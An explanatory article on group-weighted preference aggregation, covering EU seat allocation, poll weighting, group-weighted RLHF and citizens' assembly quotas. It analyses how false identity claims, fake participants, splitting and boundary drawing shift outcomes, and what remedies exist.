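# Group-weighted preference aggregation: false identity claims, fake members, splitting and boundary drawing

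## How group weights work and how they can be exploited

Group-weighted preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one decision using a rule that gives weight to groups as well as individuals. New Zealand's parliament, for instance, has seats elected only by voters on the Māori electoral roll. The European Union gives small member states more seats per inhabitant than large ones. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that a sample resembles the country. AI developers have started to do something similar with the people whose judgements they use to train models.

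A group here is any unit the rule assigns weight to, such as a country, an age band or a religion. Its members need not agree on anything. A faction is a set of people who want the same outcome and may act together. Most problems with group weights come from factions that rearrange the groups.

### Why weight groups at all

The usual reason for weighting groups is that a plain count leaves minorities with nothing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that if 60% of a model's raters like direct answers and 40% like answers with caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everybody. A user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. The paper proposes fitting the model to each user instead of aggregating, but that doesn't help where there has to be one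 answer for everyone.

Averaging can underrepresent a minority even when the majority does not win every dispute. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a proposal for self-driving cars that represents each person's moral priorities as a vector, averages the vectors and has the car follow the result. In the paper's model, a minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. A 40% minority wins about 37% of disputes when its vector is at a right angle to the majority's, and about 26% when the angle is 150 degrees.

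Another reason is that samples are skewed, because the people who rate AI answers are mostly whoever was easy to recruit. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, took a public dataset with 1,394 raters and trained models on two versions of it that matched US adults on seven traits such as age, religion and education. One version kept only 145 raters, chosen by lottery to fill demographic quotas, as in citizens' assemblies. The other kept everyone and weighted each rater by their chance of being chosen in that lottery. An automated judge then compared the models' answers against 75 principles drawn from a representative US panel. The quota model beat the model trained on all the unweighted data 62% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52% of the time, which is a small gain. Although the 145 raters matched US adults on the seven traits,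 only 56 of them were based in the United States, because country was not one of those traits.

Pollsters have dealt with this for much longer. They sometimes deliberately recruit extra members of a small group, as Pew Research Center (2026) did with non-Hispanic Asian adults in a March 2026 panel survey. They then usually weight those respondents down to the group's share of the population, so each one counts for less.

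Another reason to weight groups is that their stakes can differ. If a whole country votes on a dam that will flood one valley and every vote counts equally, the valley's residents get only a small share of the vote on whether they keep their homes. Federations make a related argument about small states. Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, defends extra seats for small countries because members of the European Parliament connect national debate to European debate, so each country's main parties need seats. At Germany's ratio of seats to people, Malta would have about half a seat.

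### The weight formula

Most of these schemes fit one formula. Let group *g* have n_g members, and let s_g(o) be the average support for option *o* inside the group, from 0 to 1. The rule gives the group a weight W(n_g), and the score of the option is

S(o) = Σ_g W(n_g) × s_g(o)

A group's share of the decision is its weight, W(n_g), divided by the sum of all the weights. Its per-head influence, W(n_g)/n_g, is how much one member's support counts.

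Suppose 100 people judge how an AI assistant should answer a contested question. Sixty of them, group A, want answer X, and the other forty, group B, want answer Y.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share of weight for Y | Influence of one B member, with one A member as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, W(n) = n | 60 | 40 | 40% | 1 |
| Square root, W(n) = √n | 7.75 | 6.32 | 45% | 1.22 |
| Equal groups, W(n) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.5 |

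Headcount weighting gives each person one vote. The other two rules help B by making each member of B count for more than a member of A. Any rule that gives a small group more weight than its headcount would has to do this.

The European Parliament is a large working example. Germany has 96 of its 720 seats, while Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus have six each, according to the European Parliament's *How are MEPs elected?*. EU law calls the principle degressive proportionality. The Official Journal of the European Union (2023) defines it through the ratio of population to seats, so a member from a more populous state represents more citizens. In the formula, W(n) rises with n while W(n)/n falls. At the extremes, a Maltese vote has almost ten times the impact of a German one, according to Müller.

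His paper also shows why groups and factions need separate names. The weights go to states, but the parliament works through European parties. In a hypothetical election for 180 national seats, one party wins 56 seats with 35% of the vote, while a rival wins 60 seats with 33%. This can happen when the rival's support is concentrated in small states. Müller would keep the state weights and add EU-wide seats to bring each party's total into line with its share of the vote.

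One person can have a lot of influence when a rule balances many small categories at once. In 2016, a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times included a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois who supported Donald Trump and, as far as anyone knows, answered honestly. *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016) reported that he sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent in a panel of about 3,000, and could improve Trump's margin by a point on his own. The Los Angeles Times' reply, *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), said his effect was often less than a point, but acknowledged that a handful of respondents may not resemble the group they represent and that heavy weights magnify the error.

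### From weights to a trained model

The effect of a change in weight depends on the decision rule. If the highest score wins, Y loses whether its share is 40% or 45%. If answers are chosen by lottery or mixed in proportion to the shares, each additional percentage point increases Y's chance of being chosen or its proportion of the mixture.

AI training falls somewhere between the two. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. This model gives each answer X a score r(X), so that the chance of a rater preferring X to Y is e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without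 a separate reward model.

In the example, the fitted rewards differ by ln(60/40), about 0.41, which accurately reflects the 60/40 split. The second step loses this information, because a model that simply maximises reward gives answer X every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two groups of almost equal size. The slightly larger group always gets its answer, so a tiny change in group sizes reverses the outcome.

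In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β, which softens the result a little. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often, the trained model's odds for X are in theory (60/40)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the value Sana and colleagues use, the odds are about 58 to 1, and Y appears in under 2% of answers. Square-root weights reduce the odds to about 7.6 to 1 and raise Y's share to about 12%. Five extra points of weight therefore make Y appear nearly seven times as often, which gives a faction good reason to compete for even a few points.

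Experiments also find amplification. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built eleven sets of training data from survey answers. One demographic group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the opposing group's answers made up the rest. The researchers trained three open models on each set, using five sequences of methods. All five sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the data covered, but the results were roughly proportional to the groups' shares when the models reasoned before answering. The data used only each group's majority answer, so it already excluded dissenters within the group.

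The same experiments show that giving a group half of the data does not guarantee it half of the influence. When a model already leaned towards one party, a further round of DPO on balanced data left most of the lean in place. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to bring a strongly leaning model back to even, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, needed only roughly balanced data.

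### Four ways to exploit group weights

A false claim changes a real participant's label by reporting a membership or trait they lack. If ten members of A say they belong to B and still support X, each group has 50 members on paper. A fifth of the members listed under B now support X, and under equal weights support for Y drops from 50% to 40%. Kim and colleagues note that group-based training methods generally assume clear labels for their raters, and false claims violate that assumption.

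Some people make false identity claims without trying to influence the result. Pew Research Center finds that bogus respondents in paid online polls disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out those groups and the claim gets them into more surveys. In a 2023 study, the average error for those two groups was nearly twice that for the whole population. The Los Angeles Times poll weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, and some people falsely claim, out of vanity, to have backed the winner. Screening out bogus respondents can increase error. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that one of three methods it tried, matching respondents to voter files, did so because it threw out valid cases.

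A sybil is an extra, fake participant controlled by someone who already takes part. Under headcount, one supporter of Y who opens 20 extra accounts in B lifts Y from 40% to 50%. Under equal weights, those accounts have no effect, because B's weight is fixed and its members already all support Y. Fake accounts can still change the result under equal weights by joining the opposing group. Forty false members of B who support X would cut Y to 25%. Sana and colleagues limit the influence of prolific raters by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, which they describe as "one person, one voice". The division applies to each account, so a person with five accounts is counted five times.

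Splitting and merging change how participants are divided into groups (the partition) but not who participates. If B registers as two groups of 20, equal group weights give Y two thirds of the total weight. Merging helps groups that are too small to receive any weight. For example, two groups of 30 can merge to meet a minimum size of 50. Müller welcomes a similar incentive in his plan for the European Parliament. National parties that belong to no European party would get no top-up seats, so they would have a reason to join one.

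Boundary drawing also changes how people are divided into groups, and it is done by whoever has the authority to define those groups. If an organiser puts 20 supporters of Y in one group and the remaining 80 people, 20 of whom also support Y, in another, Y gets 62.5% under equal weights. If the organiser sets apart 20 supporters of X instead, Y gets 25%. Every participant can be honest in both cases, and the organiser may be too, since someone has to draw the boundaries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in a set of international surveys as one group, and the averaging version of its method counts all countries equally, whatever their population. Grouping the same respondents by age or religion would have distributed the weight differently.

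| Manipulation | What changes | Y under headcount | Y under square root | Y under equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Ten members of A claim to belong to B | A label | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| One supporter of Y adds 20 fake members to B | The number of participants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B registers as two groups of 20 | The partition | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| An organiser sets apart 20 supporters of Y | Who sets the partition | 40% | 50% | 62.5% |

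Weighting by headcount can be exploited only with fake accounts. Each person has the same influence in every group, so nobody gains by changing a label or a boundary. This holds as long as each group passes on its members' support in proportion. Winner-take-all electoral districts are open to boundary drawing even when they are equal in size. The two rules that protect B are open to false claims, splitting and boundary drawing because they make membership of a small group valuable.

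### Misreported preferences are a different problem

In every row of the table, the real participants state honestly which answer they want. Social choice theory has a large literature on the opposite case, in which membership stays fixed and people lie about their preferences. It calls a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by such a lie. The rule in the 60/40 example is strategyproof, because with only two answers on offer, a participant can never help the one they prefer by voting for the other, yet all four manipulations still work.

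With richer choices, raters can gain by lying about their preferences. In the self-driving-car model of Feffer and colleagues, the majority can always report a vector that cancels the minority's influence, and whenever the game settles into a stable pair of fixed reports, the majority wins every dispute. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing RLHF methods for diverse raters are not strategyproof, including one that maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. It also shows that under another of these methods, a single rater can ruin the result by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

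Kleine Buening and colleagues show that closing the loophole completely severely limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k raters, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, or one hundredth for 100 raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions.

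Kim and colleagues instead cap how over-represented any group can become, with a limit that depends on the group's true share of the population. Individuals can still gain a little by lying.

Neither remedy works against the four manipulations. A cap tied to population share depends on an accurate population count, which fake accounts inflate. A median limits the influence of one rater who exaggerates, but a rater whose fake accounts outnumber everyone else's can set the median to any value.

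## Setting how weight grows with group size

Headcount, square-root and equal weights all belong to the family W(n) = n^a, where a is 1 for headcount, 1/2 for the square root and 0 for equal weights. A lower exponent gives small groups more weight relative to large ones and changes which manipulations are advantageous.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose a group of n people registers as k equal groups. Each of them has n/k members and a weight of (n/k)^a, so together they weigh

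k × (n/k)^a = n^a × k^(1−a)

Splitting therefore multiplies the group's total weight by k^(1−a). When a is below 1, this factor is greater than 1, so a group gains weight by splitting. Two halves together weigh twice as much as the whole under equal weights, and 1.41 times as much under square-root weights. When a is above 1, groups gain weight by merging. With a = 2, two groups of 20 weigh 800 together, while one group of 40 weighs 1,600.

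The same logic holds outside this family. If per-head influence W(n)/n falls as groups grow, splitting a group always increases its members' total influence. Seats in the European Parliament follow this pattern. If Germany's 16 federal states joined the EU separately, the minimum of six seats each would give them 96 in total, as many as Germany has now, and the larger states could claim more.

For neither splitting nor merging ever to pay, a combined group must weigh exactly as much as its parts:

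W(m + n) = W(m) + W(n) for all m and n

Adding one member at a time gives W(2) = 2W(1), then W(3) = W(2) + W(1) = 3W(1), and so on up to W(n) = n × W(1). Weighting groups by headcount is therefore the only size-based rule that resists both.

### Fake members

Under headcount weighting, every fake member adds as much weight as a real one. Fake members add no weight only if W(n+1), the weight of a group of n+1 members, is no larger than W(n) at every size. But then two people in one group weigh no more than one person alone, and they can double their weight by registering separately. So no formula based on size alone resists both fake members and splitting.

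If a group of n members has weight n^a, splitting it in half multiplies its combined weight by 2^(1−a), and doubling its membership with fakes multiplies its weight by 2^a. Raising a therefore lowers the first multiplier by the same factor that it raises the second.

| Exponent a | Effect of splitting in half | Effect of doubling with fake members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal groups) | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1/2 (square root) | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
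| 1 (headcount) | × 1 | × 2 |
| 2 | × 0.5 | × 4 |

The two effects multiply to 2 in every row. Whatever the exponent, a faction doubles its weight if it invents as many members as it already has and registers the fakes as a second group.

The best exponent therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to fake a person or to found a group. Countries are hard to found, so a federation can use a low exponent. On a website where anybody can open a group, giving every group equal weight is a poor choice even against fake accounts, because a single fake person can found a group that weighs as much as all of B.

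Some schemes give every group a fixed base weight and add more for each member, so that W(n) = b + cn. The base helps small groups, but a faction gains another base each time it splits, so splitting into k groups adds (k − 1) × b. Each fake member adds c. With b = 10 and c = 1, the 60/40 example gives A a weight of 70 and B a weight of 50, so Y gets 42% of the total. If B splits in two, Y's share rises to 46%.

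### The race under square-root weights

When one side splits to gain weight, the other can do the same. Under square-root weights, B raises its weight from 6.32 to 8.94 by splitting into two groups of 20, which puts it above A's 7.75. If A then splits into two groups of 30, its weight rises to 10.95, and Y falls from 54% back to 45%.

If A forms j equal groups and B forms k, their weights are √(60j) and √(40k), so each side always gains by splitting further, whatever the other does. If splitting is free, both sides split until every group has one member. A then weighs 60, B weighs 40 and Y has 40%. The designer chose square roots to give B more weight than its headcount would, but splitting removes that advantage and leaves 100 groups to administer.

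Every exponent below 1 leads to the same result, because a group of one always weighs 1. Exponents above 1 give each faction an incentive to merge into a single block. With a = 2, that leaves Y with 31%.

In practice, several things stop the race. One is a fixed list of groups, such as the member states of the EU. A faction can't add to the list, although whoever draws it up can choose the groups to suit themselves.

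Registration costs also limit splitting, because each further split adds less weight. B's first split adds 2.62 to its weight, going from two groups to three adds 2.01, and going from 39 to 40 adds only 0.50. A modest fee per group would end the splitting early, though it favours factions with money. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, point out that flight search engines and web hosting companies split into several identities even though each brand costs money to advertise and maintain.

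A minimum group size is harder to get right. In the example, a minimum of 31 stops both sides from splitting, and Y keeps its 45%. A minimum of 25 lets A form two groups of 30 but prevents B from splitting, so Y gets 37%, less than its 40% under headcount. A minimum of 20 lets A form three groups and B two, which returns Y to 40%. To preserve the intended weights, the minimum has to exceed half the size of the largest group, which would exclude many of the small groups the scheme was meant to help.

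### Penrose's square-root rule

The best-known argument for square-root weights is that they give voters in large and small countries equal influence. Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 that seats in the United Nations be proportional to the square root of each state's population.

*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out his reasoning. A voter's power is the chance that their vote changes the outcome when everybody else votes at random. One vote matters only when the others are tied or nearly so, and in a country of N voters the chance of this is about √(2/(πN)). That is 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000, so multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides each person's chance by 10.

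Now suppose each country sends a delegate to a council, and the delegate votes for what its majority wants. To give all citizens equal influence, the country with 10,000 voters needs ten times the power of the country with 100. Germany should have about 14 times Malta's power, based on the paper's population figures of 82.3 million and about 400,000.

Weight and power can differ in such a council because a motion needs a certain total, or quota, to pass. In 2004, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski designed a scheme for the EU's Council, now called the Jagiellonian Compromise, that uses square-root weights and sets the quota so that power also follows the square root. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, tried to get the same result by changing the quota in the EU's Nice and Lisbon voting rules, but even the best quota left both far from it. The scheme has also come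 up in debates about seats in the European Parliament. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) reports that members of the Parliament's constitutional committee wanted any strategic reform of seats to go together with a review of Council voting.

Penrose's argument depends on block voting. If each group's vote is instead split in proportion to its members' support, everyone has equal influence only when groups are weighted by headcount. A developer who averages the ratings within each group therefore can't use his argument to justify square-root weights. It is more relevant if the developer reduces each group to its majority answer, as Liu and colleagues did in their training data.

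The square-root law also depends on random voting, which is a strong assumption. If a million voters each toss a fair coin, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. If each instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie drops below 1 in 10^80. Kirsch and Langner describe the law as ideal only "under certain assumptions".

### Whole seats and voting power

Headcount weights can still reward splitting or merging if another step follows, such as rounding to whole seats. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young analysed this in *Fair Representation* (1982). Many seat formulas divide each party's votes by a common number, chosen so that the rounded results add up to the total number of seats. Thomas Jefferson's method, known in Europe as D'Hondt, rounds the results down, while John Quincy Adams's method rounds them up.

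When seats are rounded down, each party loses its leftover fraction of a seat, and parties that merge can pool their fractions. In the 60/40 vote with seven seats, Jefferson's method, which rounds down, gives B three seats as one party but only two as two parties of 20. Rounding up instead raises each party's fraction to a whole seat, so a group can gain seats by splitting. With eight seats, Adams's method, which rounds up, gives B three seats as one party and four as two. Balinski and Young proved that, among formulas of this type, Jefferson's is the only one under which a merger never loses seats, and Adams's is the only one under which a split never does.

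A quota creates a similar gap between votes and power. The standard measure of a party's power, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the chance that its votes bring the running total up to the quota when the parties' votes are added in random order.

In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014), three parties have two votes each and a motion needs all six, so each party has a third of the power. If one party splits into two parties with one vote each, each of the four parties can block any motion, so the two halves together have half of the power. But if a motion needs five votes, the same split cuts the party's combined power from a third to a sixth, and if it needs four, the split makes no difference.

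They prove that with n parties, splitting in two can multiply a party's power by at most 2n/(n+1), always less than 2, and can divide it by as much as (n+1)/2. They also show that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every large case. This difficulty gives an ordinary council little protection, because the problem can be solved quickly when the numbers of votes are small.

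Gafni and colleagues allow any number of parties to split into any number of identities. The large players' joint power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, never exceeds twice their share of the votes. A lone large player can split into identities with one vote each, which gives it power exactly equal to its share of the votes and at least half the power of its best possible split. The Banzhaf index, which counts the coalitions that a party can turn from losing to winning, has no such limit on the power gained by splitting.

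All of this matters most when power determines how much someone is paid, or how much of a budget a party can get in return for its support. As Gafni and colleagues acknowledge, a party that splits on paper but still votes as a block may have no more influence over the decisions themselves.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi found a case where merging hurts those who merge. Three people have to agree on how to share a dollar, and they get nothing if anyone refuses. In the standard solution, each gets a third. If two of them appoint a joint negotiator, there are only two sides, and each side gets half. The two allies end up with a quarter each because they now have one veto between them instead of two.

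In the weight formula, this is the case where every group has equal weight. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) studies a solution that gives each member of a coalition of c people 1/(p × c) of the dollar when p coalitions negotiate. It shows that five other solutions from the literature give the same answer in bargaining problems of this kind. Under this solution, a group whose members are all alike gets the same result per member as if one of them had bargained on behalf of all. The paradox arises because the group's size therefore can't affect its total share.

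In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2010) use a set of consistency and monotonicity conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant power, again n^a. The two allies together get 2^a/(2^a + 1) of the dollar. They get a quarter each at a = 0, a third each at a = 1, and two fifths each at a = 2. Joining forces leaves their shares unchanged only at a = 1, where bargaining power is proportional to headcount.

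### Protecting the worst-off group

Some newer methods of training AI systems instead use maximin, which chooses the outcome that is best for the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the language model in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the model to raise that reward.

They tested this with raters simulated by GPT-4, in two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42%. A language model trained on such data beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The maximin model scored 57.5% and 60%. But its raters were split evenly between the two groups, so the fairer comparison is with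 an ordinary model trained on an even split, which scored 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so even the eight-point gain for the second group is uncertain.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. The method tracks how badly the model predicts each group's choices, which is that group's loss, and minimises the largest loss. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. On international opinion data, this improved results for the worst-performing groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that this objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. They also explore a compromise between minimising the largest loss and minimising the average loss.

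Maximin is still a kind of weighted average. *MPO* (2025) notes that it is equivalent to averaging the groups' rewards using the weights that make the average as low as possible. A group's weight therefore depends on how badly off it appears to be, regardless of its size.

In the 60/40 example, let p be the share of answers in which the model gives Y, and suppose A's utility is 1 − p and B's is p. Maximin picks p = 0.5, which gives both groups a utility of 0.5. If B registers as ten identical groups, each has utility p, so the minimum stays the same. Adding fake members to B also changes nothing, provided they report the same preferences as the real ones.

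Now one more person registers as a third group and reports a utility of p − 0.4. At p = 0.5 the newcomer's reported utility is only 0.1, so the rule raises p until it equals A's utility, which happens at p = 0.7, where both are 0.3. One person among 101 has cut the utility of A's 60 members by two fifths. In general, a report of p − c moves the outcome to p = (1 + c)/2, so a larger c raises p further.

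Splitting also helps a group under maximin if its parts differ. Suppose ten of B's 40 members report p − 0.4 and the rest report p. If the ten stay in B, the other members' reports raise the group's average to p − 0.1, and the outcome is p = 0.55. If the ten register separately, the outcome is p = 0.7.

A designer could rule out p − 0.4 by rescaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1, but other claims would still work. For example, someone who reports p² moves the outcome to 0.62. Under p², a model that gives Y half the time is worth a quarter as much as one that always gives it.

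### Where the utilities come from

Developers usually have comparisons between answers, which contain less information than these utilities. Adding the same constant to r(X) and r(Y) doesn't change the result of the formula for a rater's choices. Developers can therefore learn from comparisons how strongly a group prefers one answer to another, but not how satisfied the group is overall. If a developer fits a reward model to each group and compares the groups' reward levels, the choice of zero point can determine which group counts as worst off.

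Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's welfare relative to a model that picks between the two answers at random, which is one reasonable convention. In the example, this changes the newcomer's p − 0.4 to p − 0.5, the same as B's, so the newcomer is another copy of B and the outcome stays at 0.5. They also treat maximin as a special case of a broader approach, which maximises total welfare while limiting how much harm any person or group can suffer.

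Fixing the zero point doesn't stop people from lying about what they value. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who proved that maximin is open to misreporting, give an example with two answers and two qualities. The first answer scores 0.5 on both qualities, and the second scores 0.75 and 0. Rater 1 cares only about the first quality, while rater 2 cares about both equally. If both are honest, maximin picks the first answer, which gives each rater 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second quality, the first answer appears worthless to them. Maximin then switches to the second answer, and rater 1's true utility rises to 0.75. By contrast, under the population-based method of Kim and colleagues, a group always does best by naming its true first choice.

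Ramesh and colleagues use losses, which avoids the zero-point problem but creates another. If a group's members answer at random, no model can predict their answers, and the group's average loss cannot fall below ln 2, about 0.69. Once every other group's loss is below that level, the random group is the worst off and weight shifts to it. A careless group, or one fake group giving random answers, could therefore take up much of the training effort.

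The risk is greater when groups report their own scores. In the system that Srewa and colleagues tested, each country's reward model runs locally and sends only its scores to a central server. Their adaptive version gives a larger coefficient to groups with low past scores. At the setting they use, a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the coefficient. The server doesn't receive the underlying data, so it can do little to distinguish a badly served group from one that under-reports.

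### Multiplying utilities

Another option is to maximise the product of the groups' utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) does this for RLHF, on the grounds that it balances total welfare against severe inequality between groups. Its statistical guarantees improve with more data at the same rate whether the developer uses the product, the average or maximin, so the choice depends mostly on which idea of fairness to adopt.

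With A and B as equal groups, the product (1 − p) × p is largest at p = 0.5, the same as maximin. Unlike with maximin, copying a group changes the result. If B registers as two groups, the product becomes (1 − p) × p², which is largest at p = 0.67. With ten copies of B, the product is largest at p = 0.91.

A designer can correct for this by raising each group's utility to the power of its weight. The best p is then B's share of the total weight, which is 0.4 with headcount weights, 0.45 with square-root weights and 0.5 with equal weights. This restores the full trade-off between splitting and fake members.

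The product rule resists one kind of exaggeration, since multiplying a group's utility by a constant doesn't change which p is best. It doesn't protect against a false zero point. If the newcomer from the maximin example reports p − 0.4 as an equal third group, p rises to 0.76. Headcount weights don't solve this. One person who reports p − 0.6 forces p above 0.6, because at 0.6 or below their reported utility would be zero or negative. The outcome is 0.61, compared with 0.4 without that person. In bargaining theory, the zero point is what each side gets if the talks fail, which the others can sometimes check. A survey answer about how bad an AI model's replies are is much harder to check.

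Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a rule that draws one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, ignoring how strongly people say they feel. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a person's report matters only if the draw picks them. A single trained model can reproduce the rule's average effect on everyone's welfare, so a developer doesn't need a new draw for every answer. Each faction's chance of winning the draw equals its share of the headcount, so splitting and merging make no difference, but each fake account a faction adds raises its chance.

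## Collecting identity claims that change a person's influence

Every choice of W(n) other than headcount requires the organiser to know which group each person belongs to, and organisers usually find out by asking. When influence per person differs between groups, people have a reason to lie about their group.

The same incentive exists in citizens' assemblies, where a panel of ordinary people hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations on a policy issue. Organisers invite a random sample of households and draw the panel by lottery from those who volunteer. Some kinds of people volunteer much more often than others, so organisers set quotas for traits such as age, education and sometimes opinion. They rely on volunteers' own answers to fill these quotas.

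### What one false claim is worth

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. 20% of the population is less concerned about climate change and 80% is more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the first group and eight for the second. But of the 100 people who volunteer, only 4 are less concerned. These figures are based on a real assembly.

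A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has about an 8% chance of getting one. If that person claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%.

Flanigan and colleagues argue that no selection method can correct for a skewed pool and also remove the incentive to lie about group membership. Correcting the skew requires giving members of the underrepresented group better odds of selection. Because the method relies only on what people report, a liar gets the same odds as a genuine member. Giving everyone equal odds would remove the incentive but leave the panel as skewed as the pool.

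If enough people lie, the quota stops working. Volunteers who are more concerned can improve their odds by claiming to be less concerned, until the odds are the same in both groups. This happens when 16 of them have switched. On paper, 20 people then compete for two seats and 80 for eight, so everyone has a 10% chance. The panel appears to match the population, but on average it contains only 0.4 people who are really less concerned, the same as a plain lottery with no quota.

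### Three measures of manipulation

Since organisers can't remove the incentive, Flanigan and colleagues look for ways to keep it small. They measure how much a coalition of liars can achieve in three ways:

- Internal manipulability is the most that the coalition can raise one of its own members' chances. The lone liar in the climate example gains 32 percentage points.
- External manipulability is the most that it can lower an outsider's chance. The four honest people who are less concerned each drop from 50% to 40%.
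- Composition manipulability is the number of seats, on average, that it can shift between groups. The liar takes 0.4 of a seat from the less concerned.

In the model, liars know the whole pool and the selection method, and can freely claim any combination of traits. Real volunteers know less, but they can often guess which groups are scarce. For example, they can guess that people who care little about the climate rarely volunteer for a climate assembly.

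### How one lie can guarantee a seat

When organisers balance several traits at once, one lie can raise a person's chance of selection much more than when they balance only one. Leximin, a widely used method, maximises the lowest chance of selection, then the second lowest, and so on. Another method maximises Nash welfare, the product of everybody's chances. Flanigan and colleagues prove that under either method, one person can go from no chance to a guaranteed seat by lying, however large the pool.

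Their proof uses a pool like this one. A ten-person panel must have five urban and five rural members, and five graduates and five non-graduates. The 100 volunteers are 80 urban graduates, 10 urban non-graduates, 10 rural graduates and no rural non-graduates. A panel with an urban graduate would also need a rural non-graduate to meet the quotas, so the 80 urban graduates have no chance of being selected and everyone else has a 50% chance.

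Now one urban graduate claims to be a rural non-graduate. The panel can include one of the other 79 urban graduates only if it also includes the liar, so each of the 79 has 1/79 of the liar's chance. Those are the lowest chances in the pool, and they can rise only if the liar's chance rises too, so Leximin puts the liar on every panel. Nash welfare also puts the liar on every panel, because raising the 79 small chances increases the product of everyone's chances by more than lowering the 20 other volunteers' chances from 50% to 40% reduces it.

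A careful organiser would notice that most of the volunteers could never be selected, and would loosen the quotas. But tests on real pools, described below, also found large gains from lying.

### Limiting the highest chances

Leximin and Nash welfare are easy to manipulate because they raise low chances and do little to hold down high ones. Flanigan and colleagues propose penalising high chances as well. If the panel has k seats, the pool has n people and person i's chance is π_i, their method minimises

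Σ_i |π_i − k/n|^p

subject to the quotas. Here k/n is the chance that each person would have in an equal lottery. As p grows, the largest deviations dominate the sum. In the limit, called ℓ_∞, the method simply makes the largest deviation as small as possible.

The most anyone can gain by lying provably falls in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/p) or faster, where n is the number of volunteers in the pool. At p = 2 that is 1/√n, so a pool four times as large halves the limit on the gain. As p grows, the rate approaches 1/n, and no method can do better than that in every pool. To see why, suppose a group makes up an eighth of the volunteers and must fill half of the k seats. Each member has a 4k/n chance of being chosen, and everyone else has a 4k/(7n) chance. Enlarging the pool lowers both chances, but the group's members remain seven times as likely to be chosen.

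The proof assumes that the pool contains enough people of the right kinds to fill the panel, and that their numbers grow with the pool. It also allows the panel to miss its quotas by a few seats. Flanigan and colleagues warn that the strict quotas most organisers use may be much easier to manipulate in the worst case.

A larger pool also doesn't protect the panel's composition if the number of liars grows with it. In the climate example, one liar among 100 volunteers takes 0.4 of a seat on average. In a pool of 1,000, ten liars join 40 genuine members of the scarce group and together take a fifth of its two seats on average, which is again 0.4 of a seat.

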